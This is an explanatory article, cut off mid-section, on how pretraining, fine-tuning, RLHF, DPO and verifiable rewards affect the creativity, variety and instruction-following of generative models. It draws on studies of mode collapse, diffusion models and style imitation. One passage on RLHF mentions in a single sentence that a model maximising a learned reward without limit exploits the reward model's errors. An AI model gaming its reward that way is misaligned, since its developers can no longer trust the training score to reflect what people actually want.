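# How Training Objectives Shape Creativity and Instruction-Following in Generative Models

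## What are the training objectives, and what counts as creative or compliant output?

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images or other media. Developers train a model by running it on data, scoring how well it did, and adjusting its weights to improve the score. That score is the training objective. Developers train language models like those behind ChatGPT on several objectives in turn, first to predict existing text, then to imitate chosen answers, and then to produce answers that human judges prefer or that pass a program's test. People want the finished model to do what they ask, and sometimes also to come up with something they had not thought of. Training that helps with one of these can hurt the other, so researchers study the objectives separately.

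One request, "write a story about a lighthouse", is enough to show what changes at each stage.

### From predicting text to answering a request

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it works through an enormous body of existing text and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the loss (the number that training lowers) as

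$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is a text from the training data $\mathcal{D}$, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Practitioners compute it as a cross-entropy loss, token by token. Suppose a training text reads "the keeper climbed the stairs". If the model gave "stairs" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss; if it gave only 0.05, the word adds 3.0. Nothing in the formula refers to quality, so a dull sentence and a brilliant one count alike. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If half the keepers in the data climb stairs and half climb ladders, the best prediction is an even split.

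This stage produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the lighthouse request, it may write a story, or it may continue as if the request were one line in a list of writing exercises and produce "write a story about a railway station". The RLHF Book gives a real example of a base model drifting off topic. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then ran on into executive orders, a deadline under a gambling law and a stray search query about plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

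The later stages are together called post-training, and the first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token loss but changes the data. Developers collect requests with good answers, add markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and train the model on the result. They leave the request's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer requests rather than predict them. After SFT, the model reliably responds to the lighthouse request with a complete story, but the kind of story depends on the training examples. If most of the stories in the set open at dusk with an ageing keeper, the model lowers its loss by opening its stories the same way.

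### Learning from choices and from checks

SFT needs someone to supply the answer, but creative work may be easier to judge than to write. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert illustrates this by showing two unlabelled poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asking the audience which is better.

For the lighthouse request, raters would read two stories and pick one. A reward model turns many such choices into a score. It is usually the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a request and its answer. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

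$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the logarithm of $p_i$ and serves as the score. The last expression is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the gap between the two scores, so only the gap matters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means the judge picks the higher-scoring story 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to 88%. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to this loss, while a pair it ranks wrongly adds a lot.

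The formula gives each story a single score for all judges. If half the raters love a strange lighthouse story and half can't stand it, their choices split evenly when they compare it with a plain one. The two stories then get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model becomes the target. The language model writes a number of lighthouse stories, the reward model scores each, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the high-scoring stories more likely. This feedback concerns the whole answer, where SFT corrects one token at a time, and it also pushes the model away from answers that score badly. Since the reward model only approximates what people like, a model that maximises its score without limit ends up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

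$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers $y$ to the request $x$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model $\pi$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the model from the start of this stage. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference to gain reward. In theory, the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted towards high-scoring answers.

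Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective more directly. According to the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it takes gradient steps on the preference pairs without a reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen story relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

Verifiable rewards replace the human judge with a program that runs a unit test on code, or compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and returns a reward if the result is right. For the lighthouse request, such a program can count the words or confirm that a lighthouse appears, but it cannot check whether the ending works. Verifiable rewards therefore affect story writing through a request's explicit constraints, or indirectly, through whatever training on mathematics and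 code does to the model as a whole.

Developers combine these objectives in different amounts and orders. The RLHF Book describes three recipes. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for RLHF. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a small run with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied mainly on verifiable rewards, which followed a short SFT stage. It then had a second round of SFT on roughly 800,000 samples and a last stage that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models. Reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining, though Lambert reports that the share has grown since. Because post-training varies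 this much, a finding about one recipe may not hold for another.

### New and valuable

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires a product to be both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the reason for the second condition to Kant, who remarked that "there can be original nonsense". A random string of letters, for example, is new but has no value. Researchers variously define value as usefulness, effectiveness or fitness for the task. Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* uses originality and effectiveness, and proposes combining their scores with a weighted geometric mean. If the scores were simply added, a wholly unoriginal story could still score well by being competent, but a geometric mean multiplies them, so a zero on either makes the total zero.

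Philosophers dispute the value condition, mostly over harmful inventions. A new method of torture seems creative but is certainly not good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird counter with an elaborate device that kills its victims too quickly to work even as torture, which they still think may be creative. The dispute matters less for stories, because someone who asks for a story wants one that is good of its kind, so Gaut's version is enough.

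Whether an idea is novel depends on whom it is new to. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise to the two standard conditions for creativity and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, because it is new to her, but not historically creative, or H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Boden also describes three ways to be creative: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring the possibilities of an established style, and changing the style's rules so that formerly impossible ideas become possible.

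Boden's example is hard to apply to a language model, which has almost certainly met *Macbeth* in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose main pretraining set contains about 6 trillion tokens. For such a model, "new to its maker" would have to mean something like "neither in the training data nor a light rewording of it", and outsiders can check that only if the developer has published the data. Boden would also give the girl less credit if an adult had talked around the subject and mentioned one or more of the key ideas, and a detailed prompt gives a model much the same help.

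Some philosophers would stop the inquiry here because they think only an agent can be creative. A snowflake, for example, may be new and beautiful without being creative. Boden sets that question aside and asks whether computers can produce ideas that at least appear creative. Experiments on language models can do the same because they evaluate only the text.

### Quality, variety and compliance

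Compliance means doing what the instruction says, including its explicit constraints. It is easily confused with quality, and both are easily confused with variety. Suppose a model responds ten times to the request "write a story about a lighthouse, under 300 words, with no storm in it". All ten stories are competent and short enough, but two contain a storm, and all ten are about an old keeper on his last night before the lamp is automated.

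If an editor sharpens the sentences but leaves the plots, lengths and storms unchanged, only quality improves. Variety increases if seven of the keeper stories are then replaced with equally competent stories about other people, such as a painter who has to repaint the tower every summer or a child who counts the flashes to get to sleep, though a reader who sees only one story couldn't tell. Compliance becomes perfect if the two stories with a storm get an equally well-written fog instead, but this doesn't make the stories better or more varied.

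A model shows mode collapse when its outputs concentrate on a few kinds although many would be acceptable. As the ten keepers suggest, this can happen even when the model follows every instruction. Variety also differs from novelty in Boden's sense, since sixteen very different stories could all retell existing ones, and a model could write the same unprecedented story sixteen times.

### How researchers measure them

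Quality is usually measured with a blind pairwise test, in which a reader chooses between two texts without knowing who or what wrote them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 readers from creative-writing degree (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compare pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words. In each pair, a trained writer had written one excerpt and a model the other, both imitating the same well-known author. Readers chose once for fidelity to the author's style and once for writing quality. Because the instruction was to imitate the author, the first choice comes close to a test of compliance.

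The results are reported as odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers choose the AI's text by the odds that they choose the human's. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI. Because readers choose between the two texts, the ratio looks larger than the preference it measures. For models fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the AI's estimated chance of winning on style among MFA readers was 74%. The AI's odds were 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the human's were 0.26/0.74, or 0.35, so the ratio was about 8 (the published figure is 8.16). Reading 8.16 as odds of "eight to one" would wrongly imply that the AI wins 89% of the time. The ratio of 1.87 for quality in the same group corresponds to a win rate of only 58%.

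The result of a pairwise comparison also depends on who the readers are. When the models had only a prompt and no extra training, the odds ratio for quality was 0.13 among MFA readers and 1.82 among general readers, so the two groups disagreed about which side wrote better. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among MFA readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

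Measuring variety takes a set of outputs. Karouzos and colleagues draw 16 answers to each prompt and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Semantic diversity is then the average distance between pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $K$ is the number of outputs and $e_i$ the embedding of output $i$. A value near 0 means that all the outputs say much the same thing, and a value near 1 means that they have little in common. Counting distinct words would not do instead. Across the post-training of one Olmo 3 model, a measure of distinct word sequences in its stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The later stories used more varied wording to tell more similar tales.

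An average distance is hard to interpret, and it flattens out as variety grows. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a remedy from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. Their method starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every pair of $n$ outputs, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly unlike. It divides the table by $n$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which are never negative and add up to 1, so that one can treat them as shares of a population. The score is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

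$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The measure runs from 1, when all the outputs are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of diversity measures, places it in a family that mostly estimates an effective number of distinct elements.

Suppose nine of ten lighthouse stories are identical and the tenth is wholly unlike them. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325, and its exponential is 1.38. The set contains two kinds of story, but it is only about as varied as a set with 1.4 equally common kinds. The table compares this with other splits, under the simplifying assumption that stories of the same kind are identical and stories of different kinds have nothing in common.

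| Ten stories | Semantic diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 0 | 1 |
| Nine of one kind, one of another | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| Two kinds, five of each | 0.56 | 2 |
| Five kinds, two of each | 0.89 | 5 |
| Ten kinds | 1.00 | 10 |

Between the last two rows, the number of kinds and the Vendi score both double, while the average distance changes by 0.11. The two measures are still closely related. Karouzos and colleagues compute both from the same embeddings and warn that agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Both measures compare only the stories in the set, so neither can detect that a story copies an older one from outside it. They also don't measure quality, which is why Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a quality metric.

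Olmo 3's base model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 story prompts, with an average Vendi score, a measure of variety, of 6.9. After full post-training the score fell to about 2.6, but the later models' stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged these comparisons, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its verdicts on creative work as supplementary evidence. They also tested variants that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. These kept practically all of the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons with it, as one would expect from training that didn't reward good stories.

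## How can a model trained to imitate produce something new?

Pretraining and SFT both score a model on how well it predicts existing text, so a model that minimized its training loss completely would write nothing new. Suppose a developer trained a model on a thousand lighthouse stories and lowered the loss as far as it would go. After the first sentence or two, few openings match more than one story, so the best prediction is the word that came next in that story, with a probability of 1. The model would recite one of the thousand stories every time.

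Real models do write new sentences, so something must keep them from reaching this optimum. The cause may be that the network can't fit its data perfectly, but that alone doesn't explain why the new sentences make sense, because a bad fit could just as easily produce gibberish. For one simple kind of image generator, researchers have worked out exactly why an imperfect fit produces sensible new images.

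### Images assembled from patches

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise. During training, a program repeatedly shrinks an image's pixel values towards zero and adds random noise, until only noise is left. Given a noisy image, the network learns to estimate the score, which is the direction in which to change each pixel so that the image becomes more probable. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows these estimates step by step.

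Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the exact score for a finite training set $\mathcal{D}$. In slightly changed notation, it is

$$s_t(z) = \frac{1}{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} W_t(x\mid z)\left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x - z\right)$$

where $z$ is the noisy image at time $t$, $x$ is a training image, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 when there is no noise to 0 when there is nothing else. Every training image pulls $z$ towards itself. The strength of the pull is $W_t(x\mid z)$, the probability that $z$ started out as $x$ before the noise went in. If $z$ happens to lie slightly nearer to a picture of a shoe than to anything else, the shoe pulls harder, which brings $z$ nearer to the shoe and makes the shoe pull harder still. The process ends on that exact training image. A network that met its objective perfectly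 could therefore only hand back pictures it had already seen.

Kamb and Ganguli then asked which features of real networks prevent this. They studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. These networks are local, meaning that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of pixels around it. They are also equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network has no direct information about where a patch lies in the image. For each constraint, Kamb and Ganguli derived the best estimate of the score that a network could still make.

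Equivariance alone allows little invention, since the generator can only return training images moved to new positions. Locality allows much more. Under locality alone, each pixel takes its value from the training image whose patch at the same location is closest to the pixel's own patch. Opposite corners of the picture can match different training images, because each is generated without information about the other. When both constraints apply, the matching patch can come from anywhere in any training image. The result is a patch mosaic, in which every pixel has exactly the value at the centre of some training patch, and its surroundings resemble that patch more than any other.

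Their smallest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A model that fit this data perfectly would reproduce only these two images. A local model with 3 × 3 pixel patches can produce any image in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes meet this condition if each is at least two pixels wide, because at least six of the nine pixels in every patch then share the centre pixel's colour. On a 32 × 32 image whose edges wrap around, 4,870,846 vertical stripe patterns meet the condition, including the all-black and all-white images, and stripes are only one family of solutions.

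The theory also predicts the images that trained networks produce. Kamb and Ganguli trained two standard convolutional networks, a ResNet and a UNet, on small images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrities' faces. They ran the theory and each network from the same starting noise and compared the finished images. They measured agreement by $r^2$, which is 1 when the prediction is perfect. For the ResNet, the median was 0.94 on digits, 0.90 on clothing, 0.90 on objects and 0.96 on faces. For the UNet, it was 0.89 on digits, 0.93 on clothing and 0.90 on objects. On faces, the version of the theory with locality but no equivariance predicted the UNet's images better, with a median of 0.90. The UNet can take in the whole image at once, and eyes and mouths are in much the same place in every portrait, so it had apparently learned to use position. To match the networks,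 the researchers adjusted only the patch size at each stage, which starts large and shrinks as the image forms.

The shrinking patch explains why image generators are notorious for drawing extra limbs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a region only about five pixels across, so part of a picture can start turning into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are already there. The trained networks produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the theory predicted these errors from the same starting noise. Such pictures are examples of what Kant called original nonsense, because the mechanism that makes them new does nothing to make them good.

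These are small networks and small pictures, and most image generators in use also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another. Kamb and Ganguli tested their unmodified theory on a network with attention that someone else had trained on the everyday objects. The median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. In many cases, the network seemed to have turned the mosaic that the theory predicted into a recognisable object. How it does this is still unknown, but *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on the theory, describes a potential mechanism.

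### From patches to sentences

The theory does not carry over directly to language models, because they rely on attention and can use everything that comes before the next word. But a toy example shows why something similar should happen. Suppose the training set has two sentences, "the keeper climbed the stairs" and "the painter climbed the ladder", and the model can use only the last two words. After "climbed the", it has to give "stairs" and "ladder" equal probability. Half the sentences it writes will then be new, with the keeper climbing the ladder or the painter climbing the stairs. A real language model can use far more than two words, but nearly every long passage it continues was not in its training data, so it too has to treat different contexts as if they were alike. Boden would call the result combination, the first of her three ways to be creative.

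The toy model also needs randomness to produce something new. The program that runs a language model usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probability the model gives it. If it always took the most probable token, the same request would always produce the same story. The amount of novelty therefore depends on how widely the model spreads its probability, which post-training changes.

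### Randomness, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) measured the change on tasks where a predictable answer is a bad one. It compared the base Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights to four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's assistant, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from the Tülu 3 project, one trained with SFT, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe.

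They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, as people do, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models. The base models also leaned slightly towards 7, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

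When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, some of the larger post-trained models produced a more even spread than the base model by avoiding repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeats, whereas truly random ones most often contain three repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers are all different only about once in 650 tries.

The next test used two games against a program that could read the model's probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the program always played the move that beats the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The model's only defence was to be hard to predict. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-weight models.

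| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model lost least in one game and won most in the other, though no model played well. In rock paper scissors, the post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to the confidence people gain from success.

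The number and game tests measured unpredictability, which isn't the same as creativity, so the last test used poems. Three of the larger models (the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu recipe) wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones, with five poems per model on each topic. Crowd workers saw two poems at a time and, in separate rounds, chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. Each combination of topic and question had 60 comparisons, for a total of 720, and a variant of the Bradley-Terry model turned the choices into a ranking for each combination.

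Raters judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant. They preferred the base model's poem overall on one topic, Llama-Instruct's on one and Tülu's on two. The base model's winning poem, about coffee, described adenosine, receptors and synapses, while the post-trained models wrote about rich aromas and the coming of morning. Across the contests, a poem's preference rank had an average correlation of 0.34 with its pleasantness rank and −0.08 with its originality rank. The raters recognized originality but gave it little weight in their overall preferences, which matters for anyone who trains a reward model on such choices.

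If the three models had been equally original, one of them would sweep four topics in this way about once in 27 tries, and the base model would do so once in 81. That is decent evidence from a small test. The contest also favors a model whose poems vary in quality, because it counts only the best of the five. West and Potts chose this design because people usually judge art by its best examples. When the poems were ranked by preference, the base model's had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, so most of them were not much liked. "Original" here means that a reader found the poem original, as nobody checked it against existing verse.

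### Learning one author's voice

The base model's output was original but mostly not well liked, while the assistants' was pleasant but predictable. Another option is to keep training models to imitate, but on better material. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this in the experiment whose odds ratios appeared earlier.

The researchers and five doctoral students of English literature picked 50 acclaimed authors, from Hemingway and Woolf to Sally Rooney and Han Kang. The 28 MFA writers, who later served as the expert readers, wrote three excerpts for each author, at $75 per excerpt and with no time limit. Writers and models worked from the same brief, which contained twenty samples of the author's prose, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage by that author. They had to write their own version of that passage. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude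 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote one excerpt per author, so each of the 150 human excerpts could be paired with a model's.

For the second condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise what happens in each one, and trained the copy to reproduce the excerpt from its summary. This is ordinary SFT, except that the request is written after the answer. They excluded the test passages from the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was paired with each of the three human versions, making 90 pairs in total.

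Readers made 10,920 choices, 6,600 of them about the prompted models and 4,320 about the fine-tuned ones. As before, an odds ratio above 1 favours the AI.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| MFA readers | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
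| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

The experts completely reversed their preference on style and reversed it more narrowly on quality, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 3.02. General readers had no clear preference on style at first, but they favoured the fine-tuned models by a wider margin than the experts did. Across all readers, the AI won most style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors and most quality comparisons for 28, so the result did not depend on a few easy authors. The advantage was statistically clear for 26 authors on style and 21 on quality.

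Part of the explanation is how recognisable the text was as AI writing. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% (one of thirty) of the fine-tuned ones. For the prompted models, the odds that an expert would choose an excerpt for style were 6.3 times lower at the top of Pangram's scale than at the bottom.

The researchers suspected that clichés explained part of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. They had another model, Claude 4.1 Opus, list the clichés in each excerpt, and kept only those that two of the researchers independently agreed on. Then they ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things a third explains. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically no different from zero. Chakrabarty and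 colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes the stylistic habits of AI text rather than merely hiding them from the detector.

The figures are consistent with that reading but do not prove it. Before fine-tuning, clichés and two other stylistic features together explained only about a quarter of the penalty, so the experts mostly objected to something nobody measured. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged almost nothing, and little penalty remained for clichés to explain.

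Across the thirty authors, the amount of training text had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the AI, even though Tony Tulathimutte's model was fine-tuned on two books and Haruki Murakami's on 22. If fine-tuning had to teach each voice from nothing, more books should have helped. It seems more likely that GPT-4o had already learned a good deal about literary prose in pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning was enough to remove the assistant's style. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give some support to this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, where they found that fine-tuned models can reproduce long passages of books seen in pretraining.

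### How far the result goes

The fine-tuning result is based on thousands of judgments but only thirty AI excerpts. If a fine-tuned model copied a phrase from the original passage or left out part of the content, the researchers generated another version, though they describe both problems as rare. They then used GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward constructions. The human writers could take as long as they liked, but nobody corrected their drafts.

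Readers also can't judge plot, structure or whether a character holds up over a whole book from a 450-word excerpt. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short passage isolates the voice and quality that a longer work has to sustain. This is reasonable up to a point, but a writer can sound right for a page without having a story to tell.

The task matters more for the question of novelty. The brief supplied the events of a scene that a well-known author had already written and asked for an imitation of that author's style. In Boden's terms, this is a fairly constrained exploration of an established style. Readers weren't asked which excerpt was more original, and the poetry contests suggest that their answer might have differed from their verdict on quality. The MFA writers lost at imitation, where a machine trained on an author's complete works should have an advantage. The experiment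 didn't test how they would have done with their own stories in their own voices.

In a follow-up paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report the same contest with the same expert judges, a smaller group of 131 lay judges, and a majority vote for each pair. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Lay judges preferred the AI excerpt in both conditions, in 56% of pairs with only a prompt and 68.9% after fine-tuning.

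Lay judges praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and one complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a writer known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and quoted the text to show how an image or a narrator's point of view worked. But one expert, after learning which excerpts were AI-generated, worried about having "gone for the easier as opposed to the more unique" option.

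This is a second look at one experiment, not a replication, because the experts and their excerpts are the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues point to a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The quiz is independent evidence, but it tested the general public, who already leaned towards AI. The group's later papers cover copying and the book market and don't repeat the contest with newer models, so they leave open whether a 2026 model given only a prompt would still lose to MFA writers.

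Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, measured how much of each book consists of rare expressions, meaning those of at least five words that occur in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One example, from a book with AI text, is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". The average share was 41.6% for 200 self-published bestsellers in which a detector found substantial AI text, 37.2% for 200 with none, and 19.1% for 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

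The AI-assisted books borrow more rare phrases, as one would expect from a machine that recombines text. But popular fiction by human writers is only about four points behind, and the prize-winning books borrow far fewer than either. Most of the difference seems to come from the kind of book, and less of it from AI. The measure also can't show that anyone copied from a particular book, and an author may have rewritten much of what the AI produced.

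### Matching the variety of a population

The perfect imitator at the start of this section matched its training file. But someone who trains a model on a thousand stories usually wants it to match the source of those stories, meaning the full range its writers might produce. A model that only recited the thousand would be terrible at predicting another story from the same source. Good imitation of the source therefore includes matching its variety, and SFT can be judged by how closely it does this.

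Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by collisions. If $p(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$, two independent draws coincide with probability

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

and the collision ratio $R = C(q)/C(p)$ compares a model $q$ with its target $p$. A ratio of 1 means that the model is exactly as varied as the target. At 2, it offers half as many effective choices, and below 1 it is more varied than it should be.

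Suppose half of human lighthouse stories are about keepers and half about painters, so the collision probability $C(p)$ is 0.5. A small fine-tuning sample may contain too many stories about keepers, so that the model learns a 70/30 split, which gives a collision probability of 0.58 and a ratio of 1.16. A sample with too many painters gives the same ratio. Averaging the probabilities over many training runs cancels these errors, but each model is still too uniform. Now suppose 90% of human stories are about keepers and the model starts from 60%. Its collision probability is 0.52 against a target of 0.82, a ratio of 0.63, so this model is too varied.

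Skobelev and colleagues express both cases in one formula for the average ratio over many training runs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\,V + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p^{\top} b\,\right]$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the learned probabilities from run to run, and $b$ is their average error. The first two terms can only push the ratio up. The last can go either way, and in the 90% example it is negative and large enough to outweigh the others. Nothing in SFT itself therefore makes a model too uniform. They also prove a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

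$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The divergence on the right is the model's loss on fresh text from the source minus the lowest possible loss. As this difference shrinks towards zero, the gap in variety must shrink too.

They tested this on three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. They had four small open models answer each question as a member of a given demographic group, then compared the spread of the models' answers with that of real respondents. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios of human to model spread between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human spread on all three surveys.

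Fine-tuning on a small amount of data could move a model further from the human spread. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started out closest to that spread, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio on one American survey to 2.22 before more examples brought it back down.

Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of model-written programs with that of accepted human solutions to 2,647 programming problems, ignoring names and formatting. Before fine-tuning, programs from two models in Google's Gemma family were too uniform and those from two in Alibaba's Qwen family were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

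These experiments leave open how much data a model would need to get the variety of stories right, because survey answers come from a short list and programs have a structure that software can compare. The author experiment doesn't answer this either. An author with two books provides perhaps a few hundred excerpts, but Chakrabarty and colleagues took only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, so a model that wrote the same excellent paragraph every time would have done just as well.

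## Why does maximising a reward narrow what a model produces?

Training on a reward can treat a model that writes the same excellent paragraph every time as a complete success. A reward model or a checking program scores one output at a time, so the average score stays as high when all the outputs are identical. The same model would fail at imitation, because it would give almost no probability to anything else written by the author it was meant to imitate.

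Suppose half of a base model's lighthouse stories are about keepers, 30% are about painters and 20% are about a child who counts the flashes. A reward model scores the keeper stories 1.0, the painter stories 1.1 and the child stories 0.9, though real scores would vary within each kind. A model that imitated the base model perfectly would keep the same shares and get an average reward of 1.01. Replacing any other story with one about a painter raises that average, so the model with the highest possible average writes only about painters and gets 1.1.

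Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) state in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if only the average reward counts, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie for first place. Better exploration or a better reward wouldn't prevent this. Even if the reward measured people's preferences perfectly, hardly anybody would want a model that could produce only the top-scoring text.

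Korbak and colleagues attribute this narrowing to reinforcement learning itself, which treats a language model as a policy, a rule for choosing the best action. A chess program should play the best move whenever it finds one, but a language model is also a generative model, which is supposed to represent a whole range of texts. The researchers concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best output, though even then the spread of a model's answers is a useful sign of its uncertainty.

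### What the KL penalty changes

Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. With the KL penalty included and written out for individual outputs $y$, the objective is

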